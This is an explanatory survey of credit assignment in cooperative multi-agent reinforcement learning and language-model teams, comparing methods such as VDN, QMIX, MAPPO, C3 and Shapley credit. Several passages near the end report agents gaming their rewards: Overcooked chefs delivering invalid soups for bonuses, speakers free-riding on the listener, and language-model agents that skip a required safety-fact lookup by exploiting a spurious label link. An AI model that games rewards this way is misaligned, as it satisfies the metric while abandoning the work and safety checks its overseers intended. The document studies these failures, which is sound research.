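
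### VDN and QMIX: one value built from many

Value decomposition leaves out the counterfactual. Each agent has a network that estimates a value for each of its own actions, and training fits a combination of these values to the team's reward. Sunehag and colleagues add them up in their value-decomposition network (VDN):

Q_team = Q₁(o₁, a₁) + Q₂(o₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(oₙ, aₙ)

where oᵢ is what agent *i* has observed and aᵢ is its action. Suppose that an attack by unit 1 earns the team 6 points and an attack by unit 2 earns 4. If unit 2 learned alone, it would see its attack followed by 10 points in some rounds and 4 in others, depending on a teammate it may not see. In the sum, unit 1's term accounts for the 6 points, and unit 2's estimate can settle at 4. After training, each agent picks the action with its own highest value, and these choices together also maximize the sum.

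Sunehag and colleagues found that learning the team's value as a sum of per-agent values worked much better than separate learners or a single controller. Giving all agents the same network weights also helped against laziness, since they then behave alike in the same situation.

A sum can't express that two actions are worth more together than separately. Rashid and colleagues give this example:

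| | Unit 2 plays A | Unit 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit 1 plays A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Unit 1 plays B** | 1 | 8 |

The closest sum, in squared error, gives −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5, so it is wrong by 1.5 in every cell. Rashid and colleagues' method, QMIX, replaces the sum with a mixing network f that also reads the full state:

Q_team = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ; s), with ∂Q_team/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent

The condition means that a higher value for one agent can never lower the value for the team, so each agent can still choose its action separately. QMIX enforces this by allowing no negative weights in the mixing network. It can represent the table exactly. If each unit values A at 0 and B at 1, f only has to map totals of 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and 8.

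If the payoff for both units playing A rises from 0 to 2, QMIX can no longer represent the payoff table. Each unit then does better by matching its teammate's action, but QMIX's monotone mixture requires each unit to rank its actions the same way whatever its teammate does. In 2020 this limit did little harm on SMAC, where QMIX learned faster and won more often than VDN, COMA and separate learners.

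### MAPPO: the same credit for everyone

Multi-agent proximal policy optimization (MAPPO) doesn't divide the reward among agents at all. A shared critic V(s) estimates how well the battle is going, and every agent receives credit for how much the estimate improves. In the simplest version, the credit for one step is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where rₜ is the team's reward and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. If the estimate rises from 0.40 to 0.55 and no reward arrives, every unit receives about +0.15, including one that ran away. An agent's own contribution emerges only as an average over many battles.

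The method also limits how fast each agent changes. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The agent maximizes

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

where A is the credit summed over this step and later ones, with declining weights, and clip keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. An agent that took a well-rewarded action with probability 0.50 gains nothing in this update by raising it above 0.60. Teammates therefore face a partner that changes slowly, much as the listeners of Vital and colleagues did when the speaker paid a penalty for sudden changes.

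Fu, Yu and colleagues note in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that this simple approach had done surprisingly well compared with value decomposition. They partly explain this result using a game with four outcomes.

### The matching-codes table

In the two-box game, the speaker can use card A for the left box and B for the right, or the reverse. The listener has the two corresponding ways of reading the cards. If each player's whole code counts as one action, the share of rounds they win is:

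| | Listener reads A as left | Listener reads A as right |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker uses A for left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Speaker uses A for right** | 0 | 1 |

No sum of a speaker value and a listener value can produce this table. Let S₁ and S₂ be the values of the speaker's two codes, and L₁ and L₂ the values of the listener's two codes. The two matching cells add up to (S₁ + L₁) + (S₂ + L₂), and the two mismatched cells add up to (S₁ + L₂) + (S₂ + L₁). Both totals contain the same four numbers, so they must be equal, but in the table they are 2 and 0.

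A monotone mixture fails too, because the speaker can't rank its codes without knowing the listener's. If S₁ is at least as large as S₂, then f(S₁, L₂) must be at least as large as f(S₂, L₂), but the first is 0 and the second is 1. If S₂ is larger, the other column gives the same contradiction.

Fu and colleagues prove this for the same game with one player's labels swapped, so that the players win by choosing differently. Their proof covers every method in which the agents' separate best choices must make up the team's best choice, including QPLEX, a successor to QMIX that can represent any table meeting this condition. When they fitted VDN, QMIX and QPLEX to the payoffs, none of the three matched them exactly.

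The agents may still learn to coordinate. If all four pairs of codes come up equally often, the closest sum gives 1/2 everywhere, so neither player has a reason to prefer one code. But if each player happens to use its first code 60% of the time, the speaker's first code wins 60% of the rounds in which it is used and its second wins 40%, so the estimates start to favor the first code and the lead grows. The closest monotone mixture can even give 1 to one matching pair and 1/3 to the other three cells. Those values are wrong, but they lead both players to matching codes. With value decomposition, coordination therefore still depends on early luck, as it did for the urn learners.

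Ignoring losses doesn't settle the choice either. Rashid and colleagues describe an older rule, from Lauer and Riedmiller, in which agents never lower an estimate, so a teammate's experiments can't make a good action look bad. The rule finds the best joint action if there is only one best joint action and the game involves no chance. In the matching-codes table, the speaker has won with both codes at some point, so both end up with an estimate of 1.

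Policy gradients don't need to represent the table. If the speaker uses its first code with probability p and the listener uses its first with probability q, the pair wins with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Each player only has to adjust its own probability in the direction that makes winning more likely. Fu and colleagues prove that separate policies trained in this way can learn an optimal code. A single policy for both players can't do so in their version, where the players must choose different actions. If both choose the first action with probability p, they win with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. This obstacle depends on how the actions are labelled, and it disappears if the shared network also receives the player's identity as input. On many StarCraft and football tasks, Fu and colleagues improved MAPPO by giving agents separate policies or policies that depended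 on the agent's identity.

### When the speaker moves first

In a real round, the speaker sends a card and then the listener opens a box, so they don't choose whole codes at the same time. While the speaker chooses, the listener has nothing to decide, so the team's value depends only on the target and the card, and the speaker's network can learn any value for each pair. When the listener chooses, it has already seen the card. Neither step combines two simultaneous choices, so the restrictions on VDN and QMIX no longer cause the problem they caused in the table.

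Delay and changes in the listener's behavior still make the speaker's estimates go out of date. Suppose the chance that card C leads the listener to open box 5 drops from 0.8 to 0.1. If the speaker moves its estimate 5% of the way toward the new average each time it uses the card, it needs about 25 more uses before the estimate falls below 0.3. QMIX makes this lag worse because it learns from stored rounds, some of which were played before the listener changed. MAPPO learns only from recent rounds, which keeps its information current but requires more rounds of play.

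COMA suits the speaker's step well because the credit for a card does not depend on the outcome of a single round. Suppose the target is box 5, the speaker shows cards A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the critic estimates that they win 10%, 20% and 80% of the time. The baseline is the probability-weighted average of these estimates, 0.27, so card A receives a credit of −0.17 even in a round that the team wins by luck. But the critic has to learn its estimates from the same win-or-loss outcomes, and during training it needs both the target and the card as input.

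### Spreading the final reward over time and agents

In a long battle, a method must also decide which moments mattered. Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR²*, split the final reward R into a share for each agent *i* at each step *t*:

rᵢ,ₜ = (agent's share of step t) × (step's share of the battle) × R

Suppose a team gets a reward of 1 for winning, divided over three steps as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If unit A's share of the second step is 0.6 and unit B's is 0.4, they receive 0.3 and 0.2 for that step. The rewards across all units and steps add up to 1.

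A neural network learns to divide the reward among the agents. It takes in every agent's observations and actions, along with the final situation, and learns to predict shares that add up to the reward. It also learns how actions change events by training to guess each agent's action from its internal representation of the battle. Without the final situation as input, performance fell sharply and became erratic.

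The total reward alone doesn't determine how it should be divided. In a single battle with a reward of 1, giving it all to the first step fits the total as well as giving it all to the last. *SpikeCredit* (2026) makes this point and adds clues from the agents' behavior to choose among the possible divisions. Other methods rely on patterns that recur across many battles.

Kapoor and colleagues report that their way of dividing the reward earned higher returns than equal shares or two earlier methods on three football tasks and three battles in SMAClite, a lightweight imitation of SMAC. In football, their agents matched or beat agents that received rewards throughout the game. The tests measured reward rather than wins, and the final reward was the sum of all the rewards withheld during play, which carries far more information than a win or a loss.

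Bui and colleagues tested the harder case. Their method, IMAP, works as follows:

1. The agents play complete battles, and the method stores each one with its result.
2. It pairs won battles with lost ones and trains a scoring model to give the won battle the higher score. If the two scores are F⁺ and F⁻, the model's probability of ranking them correctly is 1/(1 + exp(F⁻ − F⁺)). Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 give 73%.
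3. The score is a discounted sum over the steps of the battle, and the score of each step is a weighted average of one local reward per agent.
4. Each agent learns by the MAPPO rule from its own local rewards, while the shared critic learns from the average.

If two agents have equal weights and local rewards of 0.8 and −0.2, the team's reward for the step is 0.3. MAPPO would credit both agents with 0.3, whereas IMAP makes the first agent's action more attractive than the second's.

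The table shows win rates after ten million steps for five of the nine battles, averaged over five runs. All the methods received only the final win or loss. The method in the middle column uses the scoring model but gives every agent the same credit.

| Battle | MAPPO | Learned rewards, same credit for all | IMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 0.0% | 43.5% | 44.0% |
| Protoss, 10 against 10 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 33.6% |
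| Terran, 5 against 5 | 32.0% | 45.3% | 46.8% |
| Terran, 10 against 11 | 0.0% | 17.5% | 19.7% |
| Zerg, 10 against 11 | 4.6% | 14.4% | 17.2% |

The average win rate over all nine battles was 9.8% for MAPPO, 30.6% with learned rewards and 32.5% with IMAP. Nearly all of the improvement came from turning the final result into rewards during the battle. Dividing those rewards among agents added about two percentage points, which is within the variation between runs in most battles. The division mattered more when the agents controlled the joints of simulated robots and received the total score only at the end. On one of these tasks, the average return rose from 3,329 to 3,854.

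IMAP can't learn from battles that all end the same way, because it learns by comparing wins with losses. Storing past battles probably helps, since IMAP can reuse one rare win in many comparisons, while MAPPO uses it briefly and discards it.

Bui and colleagues also prove that local credit can lead agents away from the team's learned score if their actions change their teammates' later rewards. They bound the error when agents learn from complete battles, which differs slightly from their training setup. A speaker would be an extreme case, because its message brings no reward until the listener acts on it.

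### Recent results and who receives the credit

No single ranking covers the current methods, because researchers test them on different versions of the battles and with different rewards. Bui and colleagues' nine-battle comparison doesn't include VDN or QMIX. *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a memory of past episodes to QPLEX and another value decomposition method, and reports an average win-rate gain of 24% on three of SMAC's hardest battles. On the three SMAClite battles with a withheld total, IMAP did best on two and Kapoor and colleagues' method on the other.

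Some tasks provide a reward for each agent, and adding these up loses information. Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, keep the rewards separate. An agent that learns only from its own reward may neglect its teammates, but one that learns from the total receives credit for events it couldn't have influenced. Le and Ta therefore count a teammate's reward only from the time the agent's action could first have affected that teammate. Suppose a teammate collects food at steps 4 and 9, and an action at step 3 couldn't have affected that teammate before step 6. The action then receives credit only for the food at step 9.

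To find out who affects whom, they train two networks to guess an agent's action. One sees only that agent's situation, and the other also sees a teammate's situation before and after the action. If the second network's uncertainty is below 90% of the first's, the method links the two agents. In a foraging game where agents must often load food together, the typical score was:

| Learner | Own reward only | Team total | Dependence graph |
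|---|---|---|---|
| Separate critics | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Shared critic (MAPPO) | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The learned graph did not improve results on SMAClite, possibly because units in a battle soon affect one another, so the graph removes little. The method also cannot help if the only reward is a shared win or loss.

Designers can add intermediate rewards, but these can teach agents the wrong behavior. In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked, a counter separates two chefs, and one must pass ingredients to the other. The game's built-in bonuses go to the chef who puts an ingredient in the pot or picks up a cooked soup, whether or not anyone ordered that soup. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, found that agents trained on these bonuses delivered 407 soups in 150 test games, none of them valid. Most contained one onion instead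 of the required three.

Urgun and Gungor had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, write and revise the reward as a computer program. A fixed set of checks measured whether each version favored useless actions and how it divided credit between the chefs. They then trained agents on it with a form of MAPPO in which each agent keeps its own reward, and selected the program by the score in the actual game:

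| Reward used in training | Average score over five runs |
|---|---|
| Delivery of valid soups only | 0.0 |
| Hand-written bonuses, shared equally | 65.6 |
| Written by the language model without the checks | 37.3 |
| Written by the language model with the checks | 87.2 |

Scores varied widely between runs, and the researchers ran each search only once. With twice as much training, the best program's lead over an older method that uses a language model to write rewards shrank to about five points, too small to distinguish from chance.

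Dividing the credit differently had a much clearer effect. Urgun and Gungor kept the team's total reward for every event the same but gave all the credit for placing an ingredient to the chef who put it in the pot. The average score fell to 0.4, and useful placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per game. The chef who supplied the ingredients was in the speaker's position, since its work led to a reward only through what its partner did next. Once it received no share of that reward, it stopped supplying ingredients.

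## Several language models reporting to one listener

A language model that reports to a listener earns a reward only through what the listener does next. When several models report to the same listener, credit for the result also has to be divided among them.

*Bridging Blind Spots With Words*, by Soumyabrata Chaudhuri and Joydeep Ghosh, studies teams of two to six speakers that each see one view of the same scene. A question might ask how many tennis courts appear across five aerial photographs. Each speaker gets the question and its own view, and writes a message of up to 60 words without reading the others' messages. The listener sees no images. It reads the question, the answer options and all the messages, then picks an option. The speakers never see the options, so they can't name one in their messages.

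In the main experiment, every role uses the same open vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Training changes only the speakers, which share one set of trained weights.

### What a frozen listener changes

Chaudhuri and Ghosh freeze the listener, so the same messages for the same question always get the same score, and the speakers' past experience with the listener stays valid. The listener already reads English, so the speakers don't have to invent a code and only have to learn what information it needs.

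With the listener frozen, the speakers still learn alongside one another. If speaker 2 starts to mention a church that both can see, speaker 1 gains less by mentioning it too. The listener also can't learn to interpret the reports better, so any improvement has to come from the messages.

The reward is the probability the listener assigns to the right option, and computing it takes one pass through the listener's network. Researchers can therefore delete or replace one message and score the set again, which wasn't possible in a StarCraft battle.

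### Three rules for dividing the credit

For each question the speakers write K sets of messages, four in these experiments, and the listener scores each set. Let Rₖ be the score of set k, and let μ and σ be the average and standard deviation of the scores for that question. Joint credit gives every speaker in set k the same amount:

(Rₖ − μ) / σ

Removal credit adds a correction for each speaker i:

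(Rₖ − μ) / σ + λ · (Rₖ − Rₖ⁻ⁱ) / σ_c

Here Rₖ⁻ⁱ is the score without speaker i's message, λ is the weight of the correction, and σ_c is the standard deviation of the differences Rₖ − Rₖ⁻ⁱ. Each of these differences is a difference reward with silence as the default action.

Substitution credit compares a message with others that the same speaker wrote:

Rₖ − (1/(K − 1)) · Σ Qₖ(i, k′)

The sum runs over the other sets k′, and Qₖ(i, k′) is the score of set k when speaker i's message is replaced by the one it wrote in set k′. COMA makes a similar comparison but uses a critic's estimates instead of actual scores.

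Suppose three speakers write four sets, which score 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.19, so each speaker gets a joint credit of 1.6 for the first set. Suppose also that λ is 1 and σ_c is 0.25.

| | Speaker 1 | Speaker 2 | Speaker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without this speaker's message | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Difference from 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Joint credit | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
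| Removal credit | 3.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Average score with this speaker's other messages | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Substitution credit | +0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |

Speaker 2's message made no difference, but it still earns 1.6 under removal credit because the correction is added to the joint credit. Speaker 3's message was better than silence, so it earns more removal credit than speaker 2's. But it was worse than what speaker 3 usually writes, so substitution credit discourages it.

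Apart from the effect of dividing by standard deviations, all three rules push a speaker in the same direction on average. The speakers write at the same time, so neither the score without speaker i's message nor the score with one of its other messages depends on what speaker i wrote. Both scores are therefore baselines, and subtracting them doesn't change the average REINFORCE step. The rules differ in how noisy that step is. Under joint credit, speaker 2's useless message gets high credit in one set and low credit in the next, depending on the other speakers.

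Counterfactual credit can also blame the wrong speaker. In one of Chaudhuri and Ghosh's test cases, the same two tennis courts were visible from three of five viewpoints. Speaker 3 reported one bright blue court, speaker 4 one red court and speaker 5 two green ones, and the listener added them up to four. If the listener always added the reports it received, it would correctly count two courts without speaker 5. Credit based on removing each speaker in turn would therefore put the whole loss on speaker 5, the only one that reported both courts. The actual cause was that the messages didn't identify which courts were the same.

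### Two speakers with the same report

Suppose the listener gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 without any messages and 0.8 after reading a certain fact, and two speakers both report that fact. If only one of them reports it, the score stays at 0.8, so the removal difference is zero for each speaker, although together they raised the score by 0.5.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids this by averaging over the orders in which the speakers could have joined:

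| Order of joining | Speaker 1 adds | Speaker 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2, then 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For n speakers, the value of speaker i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all groups S that leave out speaker i, |S| is the number of speakers in the group, and v(S) is the score with only that group's messages. The values always add up to the team's whole gain. For six speakers, this takes 64 scores per set of messages, compared with seven for removal.

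An even split looks fairer, but it can teach speakers to repeat one another. Suppose the listener scores 0.25 with no messages, and speaker 2 always describes the left half of the scene, which raises the score to 0.6. Speaker 1 has two options:

| Speaker 1 describes | Score alone | Score with speaker 2 | Removal difference | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The left half again | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.175 |
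| The right half | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.125 |

The team does better if speaker 1 describes the right half, but speaker 1's Shapley value is higher if it repeats speaker 2's description of the left half. This is because half of the Shapley value depends on what speaker 1's message would be worth if speaker 2 were silent, which never happens. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes Shapley credit partly to discourage redundancy, and leaves the experiments to future work. This example suggests that Shapley credit could encourage redundancy instead.

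Removal credit has a different weakness when two speakers give the same report. Removing either report alone doesn't change the result, so the credit gives neither speaker a reason to keep it. If both drop it at once, the team loses the fact.

### What training achieved

Chaudhuri and Ghosh had a larger model sort about 10,000 multiple-choice questions into those it could answer without any image, those for which one view was enough, and those that needed several. The table gives accuracy on the 677 test questions that need at least one image:

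| System | Accuracy | Words per message |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained speakers | 28.7% | 43.5 |
| Joint credit | 34.7% | 48.6 |
| Removal credit | 35.2% | 108.0 |
| Substitution credit | 21.9% | 131.7 |
| One model that sees every view | 38.7% | – |

Joint credit closed 60% of the gap to the model that sees every view, and removal credit closed 65%, a difference of three or four questions. Messages trained with removal credit were nearly twice the 60-word limit because training did not penalize length. When the researchers combined removal credit with a learning rule that limits changes to whole messages instead of single tokens, the messages shrank to 52 words and accuracy was 34.0%. Joint credit therefore did best among the methods that kept to the limit.

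Training helped more with describing views than with combining them. Under joint credit, accuracy rose from 35.1% to 44.9% on questions that one view can answer, but only from 25.9% to 30.3% on questions that need several.

The result for substitution credit is hard to explain, because the rule should push speakers in the same average direction as the others. Chaudhuri and Ghosh conclude that comparing a message with an alternative one is actively harmful, but the failure could have other causes. Message length alone probably doesn't explain it, since speakers in another run with removal credit wrote 134 words per message and reached 33.8%. A mismatch between listeners is a more plausible explanation. The training reward came from a listener that scores the options directly, but the accuracies in the table come from a listener that first reasons about the reports. Speakers could have learned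 messages that raise the first listener's score but confuse the second. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of substitution credit with the training listener, which would help settle this.

In another test, the researchers replaced the probability reward with a simple win-or-loss reward. Accuracy under joint credit fell from 34.7% to 32.9% with the reasoning listener but rose from 30.7% to 32.9% with the scoring listener, so the probability reward was not clearly better.

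Imitation worked less well. The researchers kept the untrained speakers' messages that had led to a right answer and trained the speakers to reproduce them, but accuracy rose only to 31%. For half of the questions that need several views, none of four attempts had succeeded, so the speakers had nothing to copy. They can still learn something from a graded reward on those questions.

The ranking of the credit rules changed with the model. With InternVL3.5-8B, joint credit reached 36.8%, close to the 37.1% of a single model with every view, while removal credit reached at most 32.9% and untrained speakers 31.3%. Joint credit reached 36.8% only when a larger InternVL model had sorted the training questions. It fell to 30.7% when a larger Qwen model had sorted them, so the choice of questions mattered more than the credit rule. Chaudhuri and Ghosh did not test substitution on InternVL, and they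 do not claim that any rule is best in general.

The size of the gap depends on which model sorts the questions. The two sorting models agreed on only 61% of them. When the InternVL model did the sorting, Qwen3-VL-8B's untrained speakers were 2.2 points behind the model with every view, instead of 10.

### Rerunning the rest of the team

Other researchers have found larger benefits from counterfactual credit. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduced C3, the method on which Chaudhuri and Ghosh based substitution credit. C3 trains two language models on math problems. The first writes a plan, and the second reads it and writes the solution. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

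C3 replaces one message and lets the rest of the team run again to the end. In training, the first model writes two plans for each problem and the second writes four solutions for each plan. Suppose plan A leads to three correct solutions and plan B to one. Each message then gets credit relative to its alternatives:

| Message | Average reward | Average reward of the alternatives | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
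| Plan A | 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.5 |
| Plan B | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| A correct solution after plan A | 1 | 0.67 | +0.33 |
| The wrong solution after plan A | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| The correct solution after plan B | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| A wrong solution after plan B | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

The second model earns more for succeeding with a bad plan than with a good one, a difference that a shared reward would not reflect. The method requires a record of everything the later models read. If a model has changed a file or a website outside the record, restoring the text doesn't undo that change.

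On a set of 500 math problems, C3 scored 82.8%, compared with 74.5% for a method that gives every message the same credit and 69.3% for MAPPO. These are averages over five training runs. The 95% confidence interval for C3's gain over shared credit is 7.5 to 9.1 points. But each model could write at most 512 tokens in this test. With a limit of 2,048, the model scored 88.5% before training and 89.5% after training with C3. Part of the gain at 512 tokens may therefore have come from learning to finish within the limit.

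Chen and colleagues also measured how reliably C3 ranks alternative messages. In the two-model chain, four reruns per message gave a ranking that correlated at 0.69 with one from sixteen fresh reruns. A critic trained on the same data reached 0.29. Rankings of alternatives for the first message became less reliable in longer chains. The correlation between rankings from two halves of the reruns fell from 0.64 with two models to 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten.

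The first model in the ten-model chain only restates the problem, so its alternative messages hardly differ in value. Their true success rates had a standard deviation of about 0.05, while an average over four reruns had an error of about 0.22. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take about 16 times as many reruns. Credit is therefore hardest to assign to early speakers in long chains, and rerunning helps only if their messages affect the outcome.

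### Removing the thinker

In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) use removal credit in a similar pair, where a thinker writes some reasoning and a solver gives the answer. Under their method, CCPO, the thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the solver's score when working alone. If the pair and the solver alone are both right, the thinker gets zero credit. If only the solver alone is right, the thinker gets negative credit.

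Li and colleagues trained four models under one learning rule, and all four scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher with removal credit than with a shared reward on the same 500 math problems. Under another rule, one model scored 84.4% with removal credit and 87.0% with a shared reward. Each result comes from a single run, and one point on this test is five problems. There was also little credit to divide, because removing the thinker after training lowered accuracy by only 1.4 to 4.6 points.

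### Credit without extra scores

C3 needs a final score for every rerun, which can take a lot of resources, whereas *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) needs no additional final scores. Like VDN, it fits the team's reward as a sum of one number per agent and action. It then samples how later agents would respond to different messages and scores those responses with the fitted sum. For text, it first groups messages, for example by the answer they support.

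Four small language models learned to answer science questions in turn, and the team received a reward for agreeing on the right answer. The average reward over training was 0.72 with COSAC, 0.66 with shared credit and 0.56 with C3. When the reward was for individual correctness instead, shared credit ended slightly ahead of COSAC, at 0.92 compared with 0.90. On programming tasks COSAC learned faster than shared credit, but one task out of ten accounted for 81% of the gain.

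Like VDN's, this sum can't represent a game in which two agents must make matching choices. Deshmukh and colleagues tested COSAC on such a game. With the plain sum, it did worse than shared credit. It did better after they added a term for every pair of actions, but the number of these terms grows quickly with the number of agents and actions.

### A planner and its workers

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, in which a planner splits a question into subtasks and sends them to workers that use search tools. Each worker's credit is the final result minus the result without that worker, with rewards of 0 or 1. The paper describes this as Shapley-based, but it is removal credit, so two workers that find the same fact would each get nothing. The planner receives an average of its workers' positive credits. All agents also get the shared reward and a bonus for valid tool calls.

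Across four sets of search questions, SHARP averaged 32.6%, compared with 30.8% for a similar team with only a shared reward. On one set, crediting only the planner raised accuracy from 47.0% to 47.6%, crediting only the workers raised it to 48.0%, and crediting both raised it to 50.8%. But 47.0% is also the shared-reward team's score on that set, so these gains may include the effect of the tool bonus.

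### Why the results disagree

| Study | Team | Credit rule | Result with shared credit | Result with the credit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bridging Blind Spots With Words* | 2–6 speakers, frozen listener | Removal | 34.7% | 35.2% |
| *Bridging Blind Spots With Words* | 2–6 speakers, frozen listener | Substitution | 34.7% | 21.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | Planner and solver | Substitution with reruns | 74.5% | 82.8% |
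| Li and colleagues (Qwen3-4B) | Thinker and solver | Removal | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| Deshmukh and colleagues | Four models in turn | Fitted sum | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| *Who Deserves the Reward?* | Planner and search workers | Removal, plus a tool bonus | 30.8% | 32.6% |

Most of the gains are small, and the two large differences, both for substitution, point in opposite directions. Unstable training is one possible reason. When Chen and colleagues allowed longer answers, the method with shared credit reached 89.0% partway through training and then collapsed to 1.9%. Comparing only the final models would have made shared credit look very poor, although it had been level with C3 earlier in training. Chaudhuri and Ghosh compare final models and report one score per rule, so their result for substitution may reflect a failed training run more than a bad rule.

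The methods also differ in how many runs they need to assign credit. Chen and colleagues use the same eight runs per problem to credit both the plan and the solutions. Deshmukh and colleagues count separate replays for each agent, which leaves C3 with fewer updates for the same number of scores. In their simulated teams, C3 then fell short of the best possible reward by about twice as much as shared credit did. Counterfactual credit looks better when scores are easy to get or when several agents can share them.

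The teams also differ. In the chains, the model that reads a message is learning too, and C3 assigns credit to the message based on how that particular model responds. Chaudhuri and Ghosh's reader never changes and already gives a graded score, so the reward has less noise for a credit rule to remove.

Some recent systems don't divide the credit. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent on one collective result, as MAPPO does. *s³* (2026) gives a team's messages, actions and private reasoning the same credit, based on how the team did compared with other teams on the same problem. It treats each team, rather than each member, as one sample so that it doesn't count the same result several times.

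### Free-riding

Credit rules should also discourage free-riding, in which an agent contributes nothing and still gets the reward. Chaudhuri and Ghosh produced a clear case of it when they added to the training set the questions that the listener could answer without an image, about 31% of the total. The speakers trained with removal credit then scored 27.2% on the questions that need images, below the untrained score of 28.7%, and their messages shrank from 108 words to 29. On the added kind of question, they scored higher than the speakers in any other run.

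Chaudhuri and Ghosh explain that the speakers learned to rely on the listener's prior knowledge. Speakers shouldn't learn anything on average from questions where messages make no difference, so something must have favored short messages. A likely cause is that extra detail sometimes distracts the listener, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies this small effect. The best of four sets of messages gets a joint credit of 1.73 whether the scores are 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.92 or 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. Speakers can therefore get as much credit for saying a little less on an easy question as for finding the decisive fact on a hard one. The correction for removal doesn't prevent this, because it is close to zero when the listener doesn't need the message.

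In *Who Deserves the Reward?*, most workers on the planner's team were unnecessary even after training. Removing a worker turned a right answer wrong in 13% of cases, turned a wrong answer right in 4%, and made no difference in the other 83%. Some of the workers whose removal made no difference may have found facts that others also found, which removal credit can't detect.

One remedy is to reward speakers directly for information. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) samples several replies to the same conversation and scores each one on the information it shares or asks for. If a message contains both a useful fact and a repetition, the reward for the fact goes only to the words that state it. This requires a task where a program can check which facts are useful, so it wouldn't work for a speaker that learns only the final outcome.

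A team can also reach a perfect score without doing the work its designers wanted. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), an agent can keep a reward for itself or forgo it to look up a hidden safety fact that a teammate needs. An automatic method for improving prompts raised the success rate of teams of one model, Muse, from 22% to 100%, while the lookup rate fell from 51% to 0.3%. The agents had learned to infer the hidden fact from its link to rank labels. When the researchers changed the link, success fell to 12.5% and then to zero. A second method, which credits agents for the effect of their actions in replays with a different hidden fact, kept the agents looking up the fact.

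## Agents that win without sharing meanings

Suppose a speaker sees a lamp that is either red or green and sends X or Y to a listener in another room, who opens or closes a switch. The team wins if the switch is open when the lamp is red and closed when it is green. As in the two-box game, two codes win every round: X for red and Y for green, or the reverse. Both earn the same reward, so luck decides which one the pair learns.

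This does no harm if one agent always speaks and the other always listens. But if they take turns, they need a code for each direction, and luck can settle the two directions differently:

| | Lamp is red | Lamp is green |
|---|---|---|
| **A speaks to B** | A sends X, B opens the switch | A sends Y, B closes the switch |
| **B speaks to A** | B sends Y, A opens the switch | B sends X, A closes the switch |

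The pair wins every round, but A sends X when the lamp is red and sets the switch for a green lamp when it receives X.

### Two agents in separate rooms

Kondylidis and colleagues simulated this game to see whether agents that coordinate perfectly also interpret signals in the same way. The separate rooms represent people and machines that perceive the world very differently. The agents don't know which switch position wins for which color. A listener who receives X, opens the switch and wins therefore can't infer that the lamp was red, so it can't learn from this to send X for red when it speaks. Nothing links what an agent learns as a speaker to what it learns as a listener.

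Each agent keeps two sets of tallies. When speaking, it tracks the rewards each signal has earned for each lamp color, and when listening, it tracks the rewards each signal has earned for each switch position. A win adds 1 and a loss subtracts 1. Agents mostly follow their tallies but sometimes choose at random during the first 5,000 rounds. They forget signals they haven't used for 20 rounds.

To measure shared meaning, the researchers checked whether the speaker, had it received its own signal, would have done what the listener did. If so, the speaker's intent was met. If not, and the pair won anyway, they call the round a successful misunderstanding. They ran each set-up 1,000 times, with 10,000 rounds in the original group and another 10,000 after a change:

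| Original group | Rounds won | Intent met | Change | Rounds won at the end | Intent met at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents | 100% | 49% | A third agent joins | 90% | 70% |
| 3 agents who all play together | 99.5% | 98% | A fourth agent joins | 99.5% | 99% |
| 3 agents, two of whom never meet | 99.5% | 50% | Those two start to play together | 85.5% | 69% |

The listener did what the speaker intended almost always in about 40% of the two-agent runs and almost never in another 40%. This is roughly what one would expect if each direction settles on a code by an independent coin flip. Agents in a successful misunderstanding could also draw the wrong conclusion about the world. For example, agent A sends X for red and would close the switch on receiving X. If it assumes that its partner does the same, it will infer from the wins that a red lamp calls for a closed switch.

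### Why a third agent helps

Suppose agents A, B and C all play with one another and win every round. B and C both understand A's messages, so they must listen with the same code. A and C both understand B's messages, so they must also listen with the same code. All three therefore listen with one code, and each must speak it to be understood.

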